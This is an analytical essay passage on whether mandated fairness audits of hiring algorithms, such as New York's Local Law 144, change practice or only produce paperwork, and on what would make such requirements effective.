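Critics object that a team forced to fill in a form will do so without changing the product. New York's experience supports them. Employers paid for audits that could not detect bias, and one supplier announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free from "any biases". A bad audit may be worse than none if it persuades applicants or managers that somebody has checked for bias. The problem also occurs where no law requires such checks. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer employees. Many newcomers to fairness toolkits also worked through the metrics mechanically.

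The usual reply is that many teams would do nothing without such requirements, and there is also good evidence for this. Formal hazard analysis is most common where regulators demand it, and most of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed left fairness out of their decisions. Local Law 144 also had some effect despite its weaknesses. Dozens of employers and suppliers published figures that they probably would not have published otherwise, and more than half of the audits contained at least one result that deserved investigation. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

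The reply shows that requirements can make people act, but the objection is about whether those actions are useful. That seems to depend on what the requirement covers and what happens after a bad result. Local Law 144 requires a document but attaches no consequence to its contents, whereas the American lenders' compliance teams could send back a model that failed their tests. No study has compared the two arrangements directly, but a developer at one of those lenders has a much better reason to find a failure early.

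Gerchick and colleagues suggest several improvements for future laws, including a central public collection of audits, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old results. These would have spared the researchers most of their searching and made copied or incomplete audits easier to spot. They would not stop an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, which would require a legal limit.
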